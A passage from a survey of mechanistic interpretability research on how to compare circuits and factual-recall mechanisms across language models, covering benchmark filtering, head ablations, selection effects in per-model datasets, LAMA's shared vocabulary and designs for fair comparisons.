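| Addition | 0.95 | (0.74) | (0.30) | (0.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.89 | (0.62) | (0.33) | (0.09) |
| ARC, easy questions | 0.93 | 0.79 | (0.73) | (0.03) |
| ARC, hard questions | 0.79 | (0.59) | (0.58) | (0.03) |

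Only half of the 24 pairs remain, and IOI is the only task left with all four models. Mueller and colleagues excluded Gemma and Qwen from arithmetic because these models process numbers digit by digit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, describes a rule that admits a model to a task only if its accuracy is at least 75%. That rule would have excluded Gemma and Qwen from arithmetic anyway because their accuracy was too low.

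Llama's 0.69 on IOI seems to break that rule because the score counts an answer as correct only if it is the model's most likely continuation. When Mueller and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two names, the right name was more likely every time. The rule must therefore use this second score, at least for IOI. Llama apparently distinguishes Mary from John but sometimes gives another continuation a higher probability than either name. Xu found the same in OLMoE, which ranked function words or punctuation above both names on about 41% of prompts. A known-fact filter applied to IOI would discard many of these prompts even though the model ranks the right name above the wrong one.

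The 75% rule selects model-task pairs, not individual prompts. Mueller and colleagues describe a filter for individual prompts only in the other part of MIB, which tests methods for locating a specific variable, such as the digit carried in a sum. That filter requires the model to answer both the original prompt and its altered versions correctly. Without such a filter, the circuit comparison for Llama on the hard science questions includes the roughly one in five questions that Llama gets wrong.

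A high score may also depend on the template. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the option labels A to D in the colour questions with random letters, Qwen's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.52 and Gemma's from 1.00 to 0.70, while Llama's hardly changed (0.92 to 0.90). The test used only 50 questions, but Qwen's drop is too large to be due to chance. The questions and colours were the same, so a dataset with unusual labels would suit Llama much better than Qwen.

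### Methods also rank differently in different models

To evaluate a circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside it with states from an altered prompt and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here, m is the difference in logits between the original answer and the altered one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. They calculate faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and report the average distance from 1, so lower is better. The table gives these distances for IOI.

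| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP-IG, a faster approximation of patching | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Information flow routes, which don't use patching | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Patching every connection was the best method on GPT-2 and one of the worse ones on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method is slow, so they used fewer examples with it. Information flow routes did much better than chance on GPT-2 and worse than chance on Llama. A newer method in the competition, which scores whole paths through the model, also did worse on Qwen (0.57) than on GPT-2 (0.02).

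Some of this variation comes from the prompts. On a second test set with new names and objects, information flow routes scored 0.24 on Qwen, compared with 0.62 on the first. EAP-IG was much more consistent, so researchers have at least one method for comparing IOI circuits that works on all four models. A method tested only on GPT-2 should be tested on others before anyone uses it to compare models.

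### Do models solve a shared task in the same way?

Tigges and colleagues found encouraging results within one model family when they gave the same prompts to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many stages of training. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, some attention heads detect that a name, such as "John", has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads then steer later heads away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Copy-suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name.

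Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion. But the overall algorithm stayed stable and was similar in the larger models. All of the models had the same architecture and training data, so Tigges and colleagues limit their conclusion to Pythia. Copy-suppression heads helped performance on IOI in these models, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 found that they hurt it.

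Xu gave identical prompts to three models with about one billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with average values and measured the change in IOI accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90% | 88% | 59% |
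| Previous-token heads, which attend to the token before | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important type of head is different in each model. Disabling the five heads that best fitted the greater-than task lowered Pythia's score by 69 points, OLMo's by 1 and OLMoE's by 5. The wording and the tokenizer can't easily explain these differences, because the prompts were the same and every word was one token.

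The differences are probably smaller than the table suggests. Previous-token heads help with many tasks, so Pythia's large drop without them doesn't mean it has a special route for IOI. When Xu disabled Pythia's name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, the wrong name became more likely than the right one, so Pythia does use the familiar circuit. The results also depend on the measure. Disabling S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left accuracy unchanged but cut the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Some effects are hard to tell from general damage. OLMo lost 17 points without its name movers, but it lost about 10 on average when Xu disabled random heads in the same layers.

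Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover and copy-suppression heads perform most of the final step in Pythia, whereas Xu found that disabling name movers did not hurt performance. The results could differ because Xu chose heads by attention pattern alone and did not test copy-suppression heads, while Tigges and colleagues also required each head to affect the answer. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, compared with 99% in MIB. Since researchers first described the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, the 57% probably results from a fault in Xu's set-up, and someone should repeat Xu's other measurements independently.

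Venkatesh compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 but did not use the same set of prompts for both. For IOI, Venkatesh drew a separate sample of 500 sentences for each model and filtered it with that model's tokenizer. The fact prompts differed more, since Pythia was given sentences to complete and Qwen was given questions. Disabling one head removed at least 80% of the IOI preference in every Qwen model, while the same reduction took two to five heads in the Pythia models.

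Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share part of their computation. In these Qwen models, six or seven heads share each unit, so disabling one unit can disrupt all of them and make the circuit look smaller. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both IOI and facts was in the first layer, so disabling it may simply prevent the model from processing the prompt properly. The control doesn't rule this out because it disabled random heads in middle layers. Disabling other heads in the first layer would be a better test.

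### One model can use several routes

Even within one model, a correct answer leaves the process open. Mueller and colleagues separated two signals that GPT-2's S-inhibition heads use to reject John: his position in the sentence and the name itself. Each signal counts as +1 when left alone and −1 when reversed, which gives:

preference for Mary ≈ 0.07 + 2.02 × position + 0.69 × name

Reversing the position signal lowers the preference from about 2.8 to −1.3, so the model predicts John. Reversing the name signal lowers it only to 1.4, and the model still predicts Mary. A model that relied mostly on the name would give the same answers on ordinary prompts. MIB's baselines include this test only for GPT-2, so they do not show whether the other three models rely on the two signals in the same proportion.

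The evidence for arithmetic is less clear. If Llama adds numbers the way children learn to, it should have an internal variable for the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues looked for it by replacing candidate states and checking whether the answer changed as expected. The best method succeeded 66% of the time at its best layer, which they consider only weak evidence of such a variable. Llama gets 95% of the additions right, so it may use another procedure, or it may store the carry in a form that these methods cannot detect.

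Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether different templates lead to the same circuit. They wrote several versions of each task, for example with two or three people, or in the active or passive voice. They found a circuit for each version in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on another version in the same model. They used the same kinds of variation in all three models but did not test one model's circuit in another.

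| Task | Circuits work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition (Llama only) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |

Copying was the most consistent task, although each model had only three versions to compare. IOI was much less consistent. When a circuit transfers in only one direction between two versions, one version's circuit may include the other's, but four pairs failed in both directions, which suggests different mechanisms. The position of the answer also matters. In Qwen, a circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

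A circuit can have high faithfulness even when the dataset contains such a mixture. Rai and colleagues combined addition with the box task in one dataset and found a circuit for Llama that was faithful to both (0.92 and 0.70), although the addition circuit alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Averaging over IOI templates could hide different routes, just as averaging over facts can hide guesses. Two models might then appear to have different circuits because they use different routes on part of the dataset.

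Circuit overlap is also weak evidence that two models share an algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks, including IOI and addition, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. With one standard method, disabling the circuit for a task did only 0.7 percentage points more damage to that task than disabling the circuits for other tasks. These circuits consisted mostly of general-purpose components. Two methods applied to the same task and model found circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that a single method found for two different tasks. Comparing models therefore requires using the same method and prompts, and checking that the shared components matter more for the task in question than for others.

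## How can models be compared when each has its own dataset?

If every model is given the same prompts, some of those prompts will be valid for one model and not for another. When GPT-2 XL has not learned facts that a newer model recalls, a difference between their causal traces may be due only to those missing facts. Building a separate dataset for each model avoids this problem, but the datasets then contain different facts, so a difference in the results may come from the facts rather than the models.

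### How different examples can make identical models look different

Suppose a researcher traces recall in two models, A and B, that work in the same way. In both, restoring a certain internal state has an effect of 0.30 on well-known facts and 0.10 on obscure ones. Each model has a dataset of 1,000 facts that it recalls, but model B recalls more of the obscure facts, so its dataset contains more of them.

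| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts in the dataset | 900 | 600 |
| Obscure facts in the dataset | 100 | 400 |
| Effect on well-known facts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Effect on obscure facts | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average effect | 0.28 | 0.22 |

A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the state matters less in model B. The whole gap is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from which examples are in each dataset. When both models have the same effects, its size is:

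gap = (difference in the share of well-known facts) × (difference between the two effects) = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

Comparing the models within each popularity band removes the gap, because both have an effect of 0.30 in one band and 0.10 in the other. A researcher who wants a single figure can weight the bands the same way for both models. With equal weights, both models average 0.20.

Selection can also hide or reverse a real difference. If model B's effects were 0.34 and 0.14, they would be larger than model A's in both bands, but model B's average would be 0.26, below model A's 0.28.

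In real data, a popularity band can cover a wide range of scores. In the audit by Saynova and colleagues, the subjects of GPT-2 XL's known facts have popularity scores of up to 1,176,235. Of the 816 prompts that pass the cutoff of 1,000, 437 have subjects that score above 10,000. If a researcher treated everything above 1,000 as one band, the datasets for two models could contain very different facts within it.

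The same band may also mean different things for different models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which studies whether models answer from memory or from a conflicting statement in the prompt, reports that the effect of a topic's frequency varies across some models. Knowing the training data would not fully solve this. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed training documents relevant to particular facts. This consistently affected what models learned, but adding documents did not guarantee that a model learned a fact, and removing them did not always prevent it. Comparing models within bands should therefore reduce the selection effect in real data, but may not remove it.

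### Designs for a comparison

Researchers can choose between several designs, and can combine some of them.

| Design | What it keeps equal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, unfiltered | The prompts | Some models fail or guess on many of them |
| Only prompts valid for every model | The prompts and their validity | Few prompts remain, and most are easy |
| Separate sets built by one recipe | The standard for validity | The sets contain different facts |
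| Separate sets matched by relation and popularity | The standard for validity and the mix of facts | Matching discards data, and popularity is a rough measure |
| Invented facts taught to every model | The facts and the training on them | Models may process taught facts differently |
| Models trained on the same data | Exposure during training | Few such families exist |

### LAMA's shared vocabulary

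*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, the collection of factual prompts that PRISM also draws on, as an unfiltered comparison of six models. The paper gave each model the same statements with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and measured how often the model ranked the right word first. On 34,039 facts from 41 relations, the larger version of BERT scored 32.3% and fairseq-fconv scored 8.9%.

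Wrong answers are part of the result in a comparison of how much models know. But causal tracing needs correct answers, and fairseq-fconv would answer fewer than a tenth of these prompts correctly. An average trace over all 34,039 facts would mostly reflect how many facts each model gets right.

Differences between the models' vocabularies made even the accuracy comparison difficult. ELMo, one of the six, chooses among about 800,000 tokens and BERT among about 30,000, so ELMo has far more wrong tokens to choose from. Petroni and colleagues therefore had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies share, which make up about 70% of BERT's vocabulary and less than 3% of ELMo's.

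This restriction excluded every answer longer than one token. Petroni and colleagues dropped two of the five relations in one of their sources because most of the answers had several tokens. They also left out the first GPT model, whose lower-case vocabulary did not fit the test.

The top word in a restricted ranking can also differ from the model's real prediction. If ELMo's first choice is a rare place name outside the shared list, it is excluded, and ELMo's second choice may be counted as correct. That is acceptable for a score, but a researcher who traced how ELMo produced the second choice would be studying an answer the model would not have given.

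The shared list also depends on which models take part. *CoLAKE* (2020) repeated the test with models including RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and found about 18,000 shared tokens. RoBERTa scored far below BERT, and the paper suggests this is because RoBERTa has a larger vocabulary, which builds words from bytes. If this is right, the shared list equalised the number of candidates but did not remove the tokenizer's influence.

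Studies that use LAMA select its statements by different rules. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) describes keeping only the statements whose missing word is a single token for the model being tested. Each model is then tested on its own selection of statements, so the scores are not directly comparable with scores on statements chosen using a shared vocabulary.

### Why a shared set shrinks and becomes easier

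A researcher who keeps only the prompts that are valid for every model can never gain prompts by adding a model. The losses are heaviest among obscure facts. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 well-known facts and 1,000 obscure ones, and each model recalls 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. If the models' gaps in knowledge are independent within each group, the shared set changes like this:

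| Number of models | Well-known facts left | Obscure facts left | Share that is well known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 400 | 69% |
| 2 | 810 | 160 | 84% |
| 3 | 729 | 64 | 92% |
| 5 | 590 | 10 | 98% |

With five models, the shared set would show almost nothing about how they recall obscure facts. Real sets shrink more slowly because models tend to know many of the same facts, as the large overlap between Llama and Gemma shows. But the shared set can't be larger than the weakest model's own set. In Venkatesh's study, the three Pythia models had fewer facts in common than the smallest one knew.

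Prompts that require no recall are also likely to stay in a shared set. Almost any model can complete a sentence that ends in "professionally plays the sport of ice", so adding models won't remove the prompt. A researcher who builds a shared set therefore still needs to run shortcut filters on every model.

Tokenization can exclude whole relations from a comparison. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, compared eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They scored only the first token of each answer, so two answers that began with the same token counted as one. They kept a relation only if it had at least 25 subjects for training and still had at least five answers, with at least five subjects each, under every model's tokenizer. Only 13 of 47 relations from one collection and 53 of 77 from another qualified, even though the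 models did not have to know any of the facts.

Choe and colleagues found unusually strong early attention in Qwen models using a sample of 100 facts whose objects were "successfully predicted". They don't specify whether all 17 models shared the same 100, which affects what the result means. If the models shared them, even GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, could predict the objects, so the result may apply only to very familiar facts. If each model had its own 100, the choice of facts may explain part of the difference between Qwen and the other models. Choe and colleagues also consider whether the cause could be how a tokenizer splits the subject's name. If so, the result would reflect how well the prompts fit the model as much as the model's design.

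### Separate sets and matching

Saynova and colleagues built a separate PRISM dataset for each of their three models, using the same seven relations and the same popularity cutoff. They did not fix how many facts came from each relation, so one model's dataset could contain mostly birthplaces and another's mostly capitals.

This design is better at showing that models are alike than that they differ. All three PRISM models showed the same peak in exact recall, which is unlikely to have happened by accident with different facts. If the Llama models had shown a different pattern, Saynova and colleagues would have had to check whether the different facts caused it.

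Matching would help. The researcher groups each model's valid facts by relation and popularity, then takes the same number from each model in every group. In the constructed example, this discards 300 facts from each dataset and leaves 600 well-known and 100 obscure facts per model. Both models then average 0.27. Giving each group the same weight in every model would keep all the facts, but groups with only a few facts would give unreliable averages. That could easily happen with GPT-2 XL, whose 191 recalled facts would average only about 14 per group if divided by seven relations and two popularity bands.

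No published study seems to have traced different models on facts matched in this way. Such a study should probably match the frequency of the answers as well as the popularity of the subjects. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy rose with how often an answer appeared in its training text, but not with how often the subject did. Part of this effect may come from guessing, because models often fall back on common answers. Matching answer frequency would keep one model's dataset from containing more of these guesses than another's.

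### Teaching every model the same invented facts

Another approach is to teach all of the models the same facts, which none of them has seen before. Mehri and Schütze did this to learn which of a model's existing facts help it learn new ones. They started from real relations, such as the one between a place and its continent, and replaced each answer with a random label. If "crab" replaced Europe, it became the answer for both Paris and Munich. They fine-tuned each model on sentences from an imaginary novel in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab, then tested whether the model would give the same animal for Munich, which they had left out of training.

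The researchers chose 179 animal names whose first tokens all differ from one another in every model's tokenizer. They also restricted each model's answer to the labels in the relation, which avoids the vocabulary differences that were a problem for LAMA. After training, every model gave the right label for all of its training subjects, so the models no longer differed in which taught facts they had memorised.

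Before the fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze had trained linear probes to predict the original answer, such as Europe, from the model's state at the subject. For each relation, they compared the probe's accuracy with how well the new labels generalised to subjects left out of training. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of the eleven models. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how many subjects and answers the relation had, and how often its subjects appeared in Dolma, a large text corpus. These controls address the selection effect statistically without discarding facts. But they used Dolma counts for all eleven models, and these only approximate the frequencies in each model's own training data.

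Two models can learn the same invented facts perfectly and still handle related questions differently, because each still relies on what it learned before. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal for a new place, Mehri and Schütze looked up which continent the animal stood for. Across all relations, the original answer behind the error was among the probe's three most likely in 21.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects.

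Memorising a fact also doesn't ensure that a model can use it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model learned biographies so well that it predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people, but it answered almost no questions about the other half correctly, even though it had memorised their biographies too. Adding variation to the biographies improved the results.

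*FictionalQA* (2025), a collection of invented events written up in several styles, points to a similar problem. Models improved least at answering questions when trained on structured lists of facts, and memorised more of the facts from more varied documents. Some results also suggested that a model might rely on general patterns in the fictional text rather than on the individual facts. Researchers who teach models invented facts should therefore test those facts in new wordings and check for shortcuts, as they would with real facts.

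It is also unclear whether models recall facts taught through fine-tuning using the same components as facts from their original training. A researcher could check this by tracing both kinds of fact in the same fine-tuned model. If the traces differ, comparing models on invented facts may reveal little about how they recall real ones.

### Models trained on the same data

Models trained on the same data had the same opportunity to learn each fact. The Pythia models, which Tigges and colleagues used to compare circuits across sizes, are the most common choice for such comparisons. But models with the same training data can learn different facts, as Venkatesh's counts for the three Pythia sizes show. A researcher still has to choose between one shared interpretability dataset and a separate one for each model, but can rule out differences in training data as the cause of a difference in results.

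An even narrower comparison uses models that also share their design and size and differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. Trott (2025) compared such models in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* to find out which parts of a finding carry over from one model to another.

### Five ways in which a finding could generalise

In an essay about the paper, Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two attention heads in layer 4 of the smallest Pythia model that track which adjectives belong to which noun. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same two heads to do this after retraining with another seed. Other parts of the finding might still hold. Trott proposes five axes along which models could correspond:

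| Axis | What might hold in another model | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | It has heads that do the same job | Prompts on which both models do the task |
| Positional | The heads lie at a similar depth | Prompts that identify the heads in both models |
| Relational | The heads work with the same kinds of other heads | Such prompts, and tests of the connections |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training | Such prompts, and saved versions from during training |
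| Configurational | The heads occupy a similar region in the space of weights or internal states | No prompts for weights, shared prompts for states |

The last column follows mostly from Trott's definitions, because Trott says little about datasets. Trott does mention in a footnote that the choice of prompts could count as another way in which the things being compared vary. Trott considers the functional axis the minimum for saying that two circuits do the same thing, and treats the other axes as extra evidence of how similar the circuits are.

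Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, also called "1-back" heads. The score for a head on a sentence of n tokens is the average attention that each token after the first gives to its predecessor:

score = (sum of attention from token i to token i − 1, for i = 2 to n) / (n − 1)

Trott calculated this for nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. He ran every model on the same ten English stories. He did not need to filter the text for correct predictions, because a head can attend to the previous token even when the model predicts the next one incorrectly.

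The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in their highest scores over training. The larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their best heads reached higher scores. The position of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and their position varied even more between model sizes.

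The agreement in timing is convincing for these models. Trott also reports that scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. This matters because in Xu's experiments, disabling such heads hurt one model on the task with Mary and John but not two others.

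Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, currently have the broadest support. According to Trott, earlier studies found them in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and after similar amounts of training. They also work with previous-token heads, so these findings cover four of the five axes. A shared dataset works well for induction heads because the same random sequences can be used with any model that can copy.

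For factual recall, a shared dataset can test the functional, positional and relational axes only on facts that all the models recall. A similar selection problem arises on the developmental axis, which compares versions of a single model from different stages of training. If a researcher selects facts that the finished model knows, earlier versions will not know many of them, so a weak effect early in training may only mean that the model had not yet learned the facts. Selecting facts separately at each stage avoids this, but then the mix of facts changes as the model learns.

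### What a study should report

Readers can judge a comparison between models only if they know how the examples were chosen. Researchers should publish their full selection procedure, including thresholds, the rule for a correct answer and any change made for one model, such as the looser rule that Saynova and colleagues used for Llama.

The study should also give the share of prompts that failed each test for each model. If 80% of the prompts pass for one model and 10% for another, the second model's results probably describe only the facts it recalls most reliably. The study should report the sizes of the sets alongside overlap scores. A table of how many facts each model's dataset has in each relation and popularity band would let readers check for the selection effect.

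Researchers should run the experiment on both the shared set and the separate ones. A difference that appears on both is more likely to come from the models. If it appears only on the separate sets, the choice of facts could explain it. If it appears only on the shared set, the models may differ only on the easy facts that make up most of that set, or they may differ more widely in a way that does not show up on the separate sets. Comparing the separate sets band by band would help distinguish these two possibilities.

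Suppose the datasets for models A and B in the constructed example share 550 well-known facts and 50 obscure ones. The overlap score would be 600/1,400, or 0.43, and both models would have an average effect of 0.28 on the shared facts. The gap of 0.06 would appear only when each model is tested on its own dataset, because the two datasets contain different numbers of well-known and obscure facts.
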